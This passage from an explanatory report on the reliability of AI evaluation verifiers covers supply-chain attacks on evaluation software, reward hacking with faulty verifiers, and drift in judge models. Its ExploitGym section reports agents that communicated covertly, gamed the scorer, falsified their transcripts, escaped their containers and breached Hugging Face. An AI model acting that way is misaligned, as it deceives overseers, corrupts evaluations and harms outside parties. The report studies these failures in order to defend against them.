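In both compromises, the malicious code was not in the project's public source, so reviewing that source would not have revealed it. Comparing the published package with one built from that source could have exposed the difference.

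### Model files that run code

PyTorch, the most common library for training models, traditionally saves weights in Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding stored objects, and those instructions can call almost any function on the machine. Loading a stranger's pickle file is therefore much like running a stranger's program. Since early 2025, PyTorch has by default allowed only a limited set of instructions, but a program can turn this restriction off.

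The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only the weights and a plain description of their names and shapes, so the file contains nothing to execute. However, two things that often accompany the weights can still cause trouble.

Some models have a design that standard software doesn't support, so their developers supply Python files that define it. Hugging Face's model library runs this remote code only if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code. An evaluator who wants every model on a long list to load has a reason to set it for all of them. The safetensors format doesn't protect against malicious code in these files, because they are separate from the model's weights.

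The other is the chat template, a small program that arranges instructions and messages into the text format the model expects. In 2024, a researcher found that llama-cpp-python, a popular package for running models locally, placed no restrictions on what a template could do, so a malicious one could run commands on the user's machine. The developers fixed this. But even a properly restricted template controls what the model reads, so one that added a sentence to a judge's instructions could change the judge's verdicts. If the template is in a separate file from the weights, the hash of the weights would still match.

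Hugging Face scans uploaded files for dangerous pickle instructions. Such scanners rely heavily on lists of known dangerous functions and must be able to read the file. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that had evaded Picklescan, the scanner the site used. Each file was compressed in an unusual format and had malicious instructions at the start, followed by a deliberate error. Python carries out pickle instructions in order, so it would open a connection to the attacker's server before it reached the error. The scanner hit the error and failed to flag the file. Hugging Face removed both models within a day of hearing about them. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the technique than a real attack.

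A scanner of this kind also cannot detect a poisoned judge like those in BadJudge, because the backdoor consists of ordinary weight values and the file runs no unexpected code.

### Stolen keys and altered scores

There appears to be no public case of an attacker using a malicious package or model file to alter evaluation scores. The published analyses of the LiteLLM attacks describe stolen credentials and tools for running more code, but none reports a changed prompt, response or verdict.

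Malicious code in a gateway can read a judge's reply and replace it before the harness sees it. If the code turned failures into passes for only one system, calibrating the judge on other systems' answers would not reveal the change. An attacker could also send the evaluated system's questions to a stronger model and return that model's answers, which would leave the verifier's error rates unchanged.

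An accident in July 2026 showed how easily a gateway can change requests without its users noticing. Two versions of LiteLLM moved system messages, which carry a developer's standing instructions, to a different position in requests that the coding tool Claude Code sent through Amazon's Bedrock service. According to LiteLLM, the requests succeeded and the responses were correct. But the change stopped the provider from reusing earlier computation, so some teams' daily spending rose two- to threefold. The unusual bills and the drop in reuse were the only symptoms.

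The lack of a known case of verdict tampering is weak evidence that none has happened. Thieves expose themselves when they use stolen credentials, and the March attacker crashed people's computers. Someone who changed a few verdicts would be much harder to detect, especially if the evaluator kept only the final scores. Still, most attackers who get into a harness probably want the credentials, because those are easy to sell or use, whereas few people would profit from a false benchmark result.

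### Pinning, isolation and delay

Pinning by version would have prevented both LiteLLM infections, because in each case the attacker published a new version. It is less reliable when an attacker can change the code that an existing version label refers to. Anyone who had pinned the Trivy action to one of the 75 redirected tags would have received malicious code. Pinning by hash prevents this, because the installer rejects any file whose contents differ from the one the evaluator approved. It also stops library updates from changing an answer checker's verdicts, a problem that Xin found.

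The list of hashes has to cover indirect dependencies too, and a single release can have several files for different operating systems. The evaluator must update the list with every upgrade. If they first record a package's hash while a malicious version is online, they will keep reinstalling that version.

The larger drawback of pinning is that it preserves old flaws. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin to a known safe version "such as v1.82.6 or earlier". It later disclosed that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a flaw in how the gateway checked API keys, which let outsiders tamper with its database queries. Users who pinned to v1.82.6 and stayed on it avoided the malware but kept the flaw. The risk is smaller for an evaluator whose gateway accepts connections only from its own machine.

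Delaying upgrades is a simpler precaution. The operator sets the installer to ignore any release less than, say, a week old. Even a one-day delay would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM packages. But a delay helps only if someone else finds the problem before it ends, and a payload that altered scores without crashing anything might go unnoticed for longer. A delay also holds back urgent fixes. LiteLLM warns that attackers can now use AI agents to work out an attack from a published fix before users have upgraded, and it plans to give organisations the most serious fixes privately first. An evaluator therefore needs a way to let security fixes through early, so someone must read the announcements and decide which releases to let through.

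Isolating credentials limits what a malicious package can steal. An answer checker needs no provider keys and usually no internet connection, so it can run in a separate environment that has neither. The component that calls the judge can have its own short-lived key with a spending limit. In LiteLLM's case, a token that could only propose code changes would have given the October attacker far less access than the owner's token did.

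Isolation takes more work to set up and slows people down. LiteLLM relaxed its release rule because engineers needed to ship fixes more often, and the attacker took advantage within days. Isolation also protects credentials better than it protects scores, because code that runs inside the answer checker can change a verdict without any credentials.

Not installing a package is the surest way to avoid a malicious version of it. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including the official client library of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't install that library. An evaluator who uses only one or two providers could also connect to them directly and drop the LiteLLM gateway, but would then have to write and maintain the connections.

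## Evaluated systems that exploit or tamper with their scorer

In the attacks described so far, a person altered the verifier or the software around it. An evaluated system can also raise its own score by exploiting the verifier or by tampering. Exploiting means submitting wrong work that an unchanged verifier accepts. Tampering means altering the verifier, the material it reads or the logs of the run. A coding agent exploits its verifier when it writes a program that satisfies only the visible tests, and it tampers when it edits the tests. Better tests would stop the exploit, but preventing the tampering requires a barrier between the agent and the tests.

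### How training enlarges a small flaw

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a common way to train models on maths and code. The model produces several responses to each prompt, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts earns the same reward as a right one, so training can make such answers more common even if the model at first produces them only occasionally.

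Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this makes a model worse. Let a be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and h the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, then

share correct = a(1 − h)

Training raises a, but the reward does not penalize increases in h. If a rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while h rises from 0.30 to 0.60, the reward rises by 20 points, but the share of correct answers, a(1 − h), falls from 42% to 32%. This share falls whenever a × (rate of increase of h) exceeds (1 − h) × (rate of increase of a).

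Accepted wrong answers influence each training update in proportion to h, so a high h tends to rise further. An update that favours right answers over rejected ones also shifts the balance between right answers and accepted wrong ones, which can add to this effect or offset it, depending on the model. In a simulation, reward and correctness rose together when h started at 10%, while correctness fell throughout when h started at 50%. When h started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, so early improvement does not guarantee that a run will end well.

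Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace strings of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. FP in the earlier error formula rose from about 43% on the examples used to prepare the model to over 99% after training, although the verifier hadn't changed. The setup made this easy, because the preparation examples included as many hint-copying answers as correct ones. The experiment shows that training can raise FP this far, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

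Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone, meaning every prompt, response and verdict, is not enough to tell whether any accepted answer is wrong. Two tasks can have the same prompts and the same verifier, even though every accepted answer is right in one and some are wrong in the other. Training would proceed identically in both, so an alarm based only on the record would go off equally often. Someone who knows what the task requires can tell the two apart by reading the answers, but that knowledge is information the verifier didn't supply.

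Such an audit can work with only a sample of the accepted responses. When Moya and colleagues used the true labels of a random quarter of accepted responses to steer training away from wrong ones, 95.2% of test responses were correct, compared with 97.2% when they used labels for all accepted responses.

### Seven faulty verifiers

Some verifier errors do much more damage than others. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares them on a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the tool it tries to use. The model has to explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. Only 124,416 combinations are possible, so a program can work out which features caused each decision.

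Researchers trained copies of the same four-billion-parameter model against seven kinds of faulty verifier. An exact verifier scored every response but did not influence training. The model's true score was 0.731 out of 1 at the start. Where the table gives two scores for a verifier, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used in training | Its fault | True score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
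| Sufficiency | Checks that the cited features are enough to settle the decision, and ignores extra ones | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Rewards relevant features, and ignores irrelevant ones | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision, and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Random noise | Misreads each feature 5%, 15% or 30% of the time | 0.821 at 5%; 0.678, 0.648 at 15%; 0.641 at 30% |
| Coarse categories | Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
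| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Judge model | Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |

The model learned to exploit the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers by padding its explanations with irrelevant features, which neither verifier penalized. By the end of the two sufficiency runs, it was citing an average of 7.5 and 8.6 features per explanation. In one late example, it cited eight features when only three had determined the outcome. The sufficiency verifier's final score for the first run was 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667.

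The outcome-only verifier failed differently. It gave almost all responses full marks because they had the right decision. This training method learns from differences in reward between responses, and there were none in 137 of 150 steps.

The average size of a verifier's error was a poor predictor of how much it harmed training. The verifier with outdated rules gave scores that were 0.31 and 0.38 too low in its two runs, yet the model trained well. The harm depended more on whether the verifier ranked explanations in the right order and, if it didn't, whether it overrated them. For the same amount of ranking error, verifiers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. A verifier that is harmless in training can still be useless for evaluation, because a published score depends on the verifier's absolute scores as well as its ranking.

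Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and models. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true score in all ten runs, but by only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. They tested several explanations for the difference and found support for none of them. The judge model's good result comes from a single run.

### Fuzzing a verifier before using it

Developers can look for these flaws before training or evaluation starts by fuzzing, which means giving a program many unusual inputs to see which ones it mishandles. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) planted 11 kinds of bug in simple verifiers for three tasks: maths answers, tool calls written in JSON (a structured text format), and short Python programs. The bugs were ordinary shortcuts, such as taking the first number in a response as its final answer, checking that a tool call has the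 required fields but not what they contain, or running only the visible tests.

The faulty verifiers accepted 83% of wrong maths answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. Stricter versions accepted none of them, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Ray designed both the cases and the stricter checks.

Ray also added the stricter checks one at a time and found that some were far more effective than others. In maths, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the number of wrong answers accepted from 100 to 28 out of 120. A check for contradictory answers removed none of the remaining 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed them all. For programs, refusing to treat printed text as proof of a working function cut the number accepted from 55 to 26 out of 100, and hidden tests removed the rest.

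An automated search using only the scorer's verdicts quickly found the bugs. It drew responses from a fixed pool of templates, and in 94 of 100 maths trials it took at most two attempts to find a wrong answer that passed, compared with the many thousands of attempts a model gets in training.

Stricter checks may reject right answers written in an unexpected form. Ray tested existing software on 100 maths cases, of which 40 were right. The math-verify library accepted all 40 and also accepted 10 wrong ones. These ten contained the right value but didn't present it as the final answer, so whether they count as wrong depends on the task's rules. A stricter checker built on SymPy, a symbolic maths library, accepted only the 40 right answers, but it couldn't read 24 of the cases, compared with 10 for math-verify. Ray presents this as a trade-off, but the stricter checker rejected no right answers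 in this test. Xin's much larger study of equivalent answers shows more clearly that strict checks can reject right answers.

A verifier can also seem strict because it can't parse its input. The jsonschema library accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them.

Published benchmarks can have similar flaws. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair real software and tests check whether each repair works. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an audit by Rajan (2026), which found that the tests for 28.5% of the tasks accepted an incorrect repair. The effect on a system's score depends on how many such repairs it submits, so scores were not necessarily 28.5 points too high.

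### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, but they shared an internal repository for installing software packages.

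OpenAI published a technical report on what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) appeared the same day. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck started probing the package repository and noticed traces of other agents there. On 8 July they began using it to exchange messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

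Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. This alone could have earned them a perfect score, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts, the step-by-step records of what they had done. OpenAI wasn't checking transcripts, but much of the tampering that followed was an attempt to defeat such a check.

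Wijk and colleagues describe three approaches: replacing the target program with an easier one, falsifying the transcripts, and interfering with the scorer itself. Agents built easier versions of many targets but apparently never got the evaluation to use one. Some agents ran experiments likely to end their own runs so that other agents could learn from the result.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day, agents used the credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to break in, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran code on 41 production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, most of the agents stopped running, probably because of some outside process, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI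 didn't connect its agents to the breach until 20 July.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues say they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or other agents' transcripts. A language model classified the agents, and the investigators didn't check its classifications in detail. Wijk and colleagues' explanation still seems more likely, since the agents could already calculate the flags and many had concluded that their tasks were impossible.

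Earlier training had probably encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and observing the outputs. The agent found a way to access the hidden copy directly and submitted it as its own work. The verifier rewarded the submission, so training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI found that various kinds of cheating became more common during the training runs for the research model that drove the attack.

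### False records and the evidence for them

Some agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. They could make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, or replace a command's real output with invented text. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%.

OpenAI had selected most of these transcripts because the agents had used the message board, so the figure doesn't apply to all the agents in the evaluation. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, such as a command that should have printed one word but appeared to print another. They looked for subtler forgeries and found none, but they couldn't rule them out, so the figure is a minimum.

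OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors use. Wijk and colleagues say that the transcripts OpenAI gave them contained false outputs. Both can be true if the graders and monitors use records other than those transcripts. The forgeries probably didn't affect scores in any case, because the scorer didn't read the transcripts.

The investigators had unusually good access to OpenAI. They spent six days there over three visits, interviewed nine researchers in some depth, and received about 1.2 million message-board entries and the transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning. They discovered the successful forgeries only on the third visit, after OpenAI gave them a much larger set of transcripts. OpenAI estimated that the earlier set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

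The investigation also had important limits. The investigators couldn't query the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's security or its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited how much of the models' reasoning they could quote. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

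The transcripts were too long to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the incident, to analyse them. It made errors that they missed for some time, and they acknowledge that it could have deliberately misled them without their noticing.

### Keeping the scorer out of reach

Logs that an evaluated system can change are weak evidence of what it did. One agent noted in its reasoning that the files it could edit were "Not source of truth." Many of the agents edited log files inside their own containers, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts by a different mechanism, so the edits did not affect them.

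Recording the log elsewhere didn't prevent the forgeries. Some agents broke out of their containers and interfered with the component that ran commands and reported the results, so the transcript stored false reports. For a log to be trustworthy, both its storage and its sources of information must be out of the agent's reach. For example, the service that runs the model can record each command the model requests, the host machine can record which programs actually run, and a network gateway can record the connections those programs make. If an agent falsified one of these records, it would not match the others.

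The investigators took 100 messages from the repository and looked for the matching actions in the transcripts. They estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the message-board activity, though the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of it because many had parts missing. Agents had also gained administrator access to the repository by 13 July, so it wasn't fully independent of them.

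The safest arrangement is to end the run, copy the agent's final output to a machine the agent has never used, and score it there. The reference answers and hidden tests should never be on the agent's machine. Agents in ExploitGym left programs running that activated when an agent submitted its work, and one of these programs sent back part of the command that started the scorer. Shutting down the agent's environment before scoring would have prevented this. Separating the scorer from the agent's environment is harder when the task is to change that environment, such as configuring a server, because the scorer then has to inspect something the agent has altered. Hardware attestation can help prove which scorer ran, but the score can still be wrong if the input was falsified.

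Separation also does not prevent exploitation, because an isolated scorer would still have accepted the flags that the agents calculated. The evaluator could prevent this by generating each flag from a random value kept secret from the agent.

Better logs help only if someone acts on them. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to discover that agents in an earlier ExploitGym run were misusing the repository and exchanging messages through it. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of more of its models and expects staff to pause a serious case unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, although that judgement was made in hindsight.

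Finally, evaluators can confirm that each task's scorer accepts a reference solution and rejects some plausible wrong ones. This would remove the impossible tasks that led so many agents to look for ways to cheat. But the hardest tasks are often the most informative, and a task that no model has solved isn't necessarily impossible.

ExploitGym shows why the reference solution has to use the intended method. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its targets, or about 270 to 360 tasks, can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Yet OpenAI found only 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. The estimate may be too high, or some models may have obtained flags in other ways and received credit because the scorer never checked which method they used.

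## What changes when a judge model is replaced or updated

A verifier's verdicts can change even if no attacker or evaluated system has tampered with it. Many judge models and safety classifiers run on another company's servers, and that company maintains them for all its customers, most of whom aren't running evaluations.

The simplest reason for replacing a judge model is that its provider has retired it. Providers also tend to offer a model under both a dated name, which refers to one release, and an alias, which points to whichever release is current. If an evaluator uses the alias in the harness, the judge changes whenever the provider redirects the alias, even though the evaluator's code stays the same. Dietz and colleagues warn that providers may retire or update versions without notice, which can make it impossible to repeat an evaluation with the same judge.

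Verdicts can also change when the prompt changes, even if the weights stay the same. A company that sells moderation or judging as a finished service writes the model's system prompt and can edit it at any time. Evaluators also edit their own prompts, often to fix one visible mistake, and the fix can cause new ones.

A provider may also revise its safety policy, the rules for what counts as harmful. This changes the correct verdict as well as the judge's verdict. If an output that was harmless under the old rules is harmful under the new ones, the true pass rate p in the earlier formula changes, along with FN and FP.

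### A leaderboard that mixed versions of a classifier

The best-documented case involves Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Researchers usually count anything above 0.5 as toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time, but users couldn't stay on an old version. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it couldn't announce them all.

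In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 text openings that researchers ask language models to continue. Under the Perspective scores published with the set in 2020, 21,744 openings counted as toxic. When the same openings were rescored in February 2023, the number fell to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% reduction, although its counts give 46%.

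The researchers then examined HELM, a public leaderboard that covered 37 language models at the time. HELM was only about six months old, but it already mixed scores from different versions of the classifier, because its maintainers scored each model's replies when they added the model and kept that score. Rescoring the stored replies changed the main toxicity score of 13 models and the rank of 24, with less toxic models ranked higher. The least toxic models roughly kept their places, but many of the others were so close together that a small change in score could move a model many places. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share of toxic replies fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

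The updates also affected claims about new methods. A paper on UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic, compared its recent scores with scores copied from an earlier paper. UDDIA's worst-case toxicity was 33.2% in the published paper and 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text a few months later. When they scored every method with the same version, UDDIA compared less favorably with the older methods than it had in the original paper.

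Nobody will be able to repeat this check once Perspective API shuts down. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will run until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw won't offer direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but researchers can't use them to score a new model's output.

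### Three upgrades tested on the same proposals

Outsiders could not run Perspective's old and new versions side by side, but they can do this with open-weight judges, because anyone can download and keep both versions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three pairs of versions, fixed by revision hash: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. The number of parameters stayed the same within the Qwen and Mistral pairs but rose from 27 to 31 billion in the Gemma pair.

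The judges scored 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, for which Zhang and Yang had the human reviewers' scores and criticisms. A canary suite of 48 proposals contained 12 sound ones, 12 with known flaws and 24 ordinary ones. The other 300 formed a wider pool, and the main Qwen and Gemma results use 220 of them.

Zhang and Yang preregistered the study in six stages. Before collecting each stage's verdicts, they fixed the prompts, settings and analysis code and recorded their hashes, so that they couldn't choose a more flattering analysis later. They logged 17 amendments. They made 14,882 calls to judges, including 1,236 to commercial models.

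The study tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. The table gives the change in mean score in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

| Upgrade | Canary suite | Wider pool | Change in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

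The Qwen result is solid because it is almost the same on both sets and remains significant after correction for multiple tests. The Gemma result is only suggestive, because it is not significant after that correction and the confidence interval for the pool includes zero. The mean is not useful for Mistral, because the new version gave 93% of the pool the same score.

Among the commercial models, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the pool, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 more lenient than V4 Flash on the canary suite. Zhang and Yang treat these results as descriptive, because a provider can change how it serves even a dated version.

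The figures for the top 30%, the proposals that a pipeline might select for further work, need more care because these judges sample their replies at random, so even an unchanged judge selects somewhat different proposals each time. Zhang and Yang measured this variation by scoring the pool again with each version. Upgrading changed more of the selection than rerunning the same version did on average, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. With the variation between runs included, the totals are about 38%, 52% and 34%, so on this analysis Gemma's selection changed the most and Mistral's the least. Mistral's 59% is unreliable because most proposals had the same score, so the selection depended largely on how the software broke ties.

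Mistral's new version still seemed to process the proposals' content. It wrote specific reasons for each score, and its defect lists separated flawed proposals from sound ones better than the old version's did. The problem arose when it converted that assessment into a number. Changing the randomness setting made no real difference, but rewording the instructions without changing their meaning cut the share of canary-suite proposals with the most common score from about 90% to between 50% and 73%. A small prompt edit can therefore change a judge's scores substantially.

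The effect of an update also depends on the task. Zhang and Yang also had the judges review 48 short Python programs, half of which had a planted bug. On this task, the new Mistral version spread its scores normally but was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient than the old one. Qwen's shift towards leniency nearly disappeared.

These three upgrades show that newer judges aren't always stricter, but they are far too few to estimate how often an upgrade shifts or ruins a judge's scores. Nearly all the evidence comes from research proposals, and the small test on code gave different results, so evaluators can't assume that these judges will behave the same way on other tasks.

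### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for an item x with a simple model:

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

z(x) is a list of assessments of the item on criteria such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, b is a fixed amount added to every item's total, and g converts the result into a score. An upgrade can change b, w or g, and each change needs a different response. The invented example below shows one old judge and three possible replacements.

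| Item | Old judge | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 7 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| **Mean** | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| **Top two** | D, E | D, E | C, E | Five-way tie |

When the origin moves, b changes, and here every item gains a point. If the pass mark stays at 6, item C now passes too, so false positives may rise and false negatives may fall. The evaluator can recalibrate by subtracting a point from every new score or raising the pass mark to 7.

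When the new judge ranks the same items in a different order, the weights w have changed, perhaps so that novelty counts for more and evidence for less. Item D used to beat item A and now loses to it. Recalibrating the new scores can't restore the old order, because any conversion that keeps higher scores higher will leave D below A. To compare old and new items fairly, the evaluator has to rescore the old ones with the new judge or keep using the old judge for both.

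When a judge loses resolution, g becomes flat and every item gets the same score. No conversion can recover the differences between items, so the evaluator should not use the judge until a different prompt or model restores them.

Someone who compared only the means would notice the moved origin, which is the easiest to repair, and miss the other two.

Zhang and Yang classify the Qwen upgrade as mainly a moved origin, Gemma as a changed order and Mistral as lost resolution. They base the Gemma classification partly on the new version being 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. These changes partly cancel in the mean. They alone don't prove that the order changed, because a judge that used more of the scale would also score weak proposals lower and strong ones higher. The extra 35 points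 of change in the selection are better evidence. A straight-line conversion fitted to the whole pool also removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals moved, which is better evidence too. Those movements were largely repeatable between runs for Gemma but mostly noise for Qwen.

Recalibration had limited benefit. For Qwen, the best conversion reduced the average error in predicting new scores from old ones only slightly, from 0.83 points to 0.81. For Gemma, every conversion predicted the new scores less accurately than the unconverted old scores. Recalibration was more useful for the GPT pair, where it reduced the share of the pool on which the two versions disagreed about pass or fail from 33% to 19%.

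### Why the same facts did not close the gap

Two versions of a judge might disagree because one knows more about the subject. If so, giving both the same information should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang had a third model extract plain facts from each proposal, then gave the same list to the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma. As a control, they used lists of general facts about the research field that did not address the proposal's merits.

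| Size of the gap, in standard deviations | No list | Real facts | Control facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 80 proposals | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Gemma, 48 proposals | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The control facts narrowed the gap at least as much as the real ones, so the small improvement probably came from adding a list to the prompt rather than from the list's contents. Two judges given the same facts can still weigh them differently or convert the weighted total into a different score.

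Zhang and Yang also tried short lists of defects drawn from human reviewers' criticisms. These seemed to help with Qwen. A preregistered repeat with Mistral found no effect, but it was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. The test of the idea was limited because the facts came from proposals that both judges could already read, and the lists touched on only about 5% of the flaws the reviewers had identified. Nobody has tested evidence written by experts.

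The versions often differed in their assessment of a proposal as well as in its score. Another language model compared their written reasons for proposals whose score had moved by at least a point. The reasons were essentially the same in 46% of cases for Qwen, but in only 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In most of the other cases, the new version cited different defects. No person checked these comparisons, so the percentages are rough.

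### When the judge stays the same

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use the term judge drift for a fixed judge's loss of agreement with people when the material it grades, or the policy it should apply, has changed. For example, a chatbot's customers may start asking about new products, or its owner may tighten the rules on personal questions. The judge still gives old items the same verdicts, so rescoring them won't reveal a change in the material, and the evaluator needs fresh human labels.

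Improvements in the evaluated systems also change the answers a judge must assess. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair, using answers from either weaker, mostly older models or stronger, mostly newer ones. On olympiad-style maths problems, every judge trained on the weaker models' answers was less accurate on the stronger models' answers than on the weaker models'. As in the case that Gupta and Joshi cite, the stronger models' mistakes may have been more convincing, so this drop doesn't prove that the judges were out of date. But judges trained on the stronger models' answers assessed such answers more accurately than judges trained on the weaker models' answers did, by up to 7.6 percentage points, though with one training method the gain was minimal.

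Kleinkop and colleagues tried to correct drift by updating the judge's prompt. They used human-rated conversations from an online shop, changed the mix of ratings partway through, and had automated methods revise the prompt as new ratings arrived. The updates could restore agreement with the human raters, but no method or schedule worked best in every case. The researchers had a human rating for every reply, whereas most operators would get far fewer ratings and get them later. Each revised prompt also creates a new verifier, whose scores may not be comparable with the previous prompt's.

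### Freezing or upgrading

Freezing a judge keeps its scores comparable. If the weights, prompt, settings and serving software all stay fixed, a higher score this year can't come from a change in the judge. This is practical only with open weights, because a provider can retire or alter a hosted model. Freezing is a drawback when the material being judged keeps changing. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, since people invent new slurs and coded insults. Dietz and colleagues raise a similar concern that judges built on outdated models may fail to recognise a real advance in the systems they grade. Freezing also gives developers longer to learn what the judge rewards.

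The best argument for upgrading is that the new judge may be right where the old one was wrong. In Zhang and Yang's study, Gemma 4's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with human reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five open-weight judges. Gemma 4 also changed the ranking of proposals substantially. A better judge should change a poor ranking, so an evaluator who rejected every judge that changed the ranking would never improve. Upgrading also does not necessarily make a judge worse at grading older systems. Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on stronger models' answers graded weaker models' answers about as accurately as judges trained on those weaker models' answers, and sometimes more accurately.

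A newer or larger judge isn't always more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested successive releases from MiniMax M2 to M2.7 on human preferences and other labelled judgments. When the models judged pairs of answers, none of the nine comparisons between neighbouring releases showed a statistically significant difference, and the largest difference was 2.2 percentage points. Among Qwen3 models of different sizes, moving from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy on one dataset from 46.3% to 61.7%. On another, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 76.9%, slightly below the smallest model's 77.9%. The best judge varied with the dataset, so an evaluator should compare the old and new judges against human labels from their own task before switching.

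The choice also depends on what the score is for. A developer who wants to show that a system became safer over a year should use the same judge at the start and end of that year. A company choosing between today's models needs the judge that is most accurate on today's outputs, even if its scores differ from those of last year's judge. An evaluator who needs to do both can keep the old judge for the long-term series and use the new one for current decisions. Zhang and Yang also propose an audit of about 200 calls to find out which kind of change an upgrade brings before anyone relies on the new scores.

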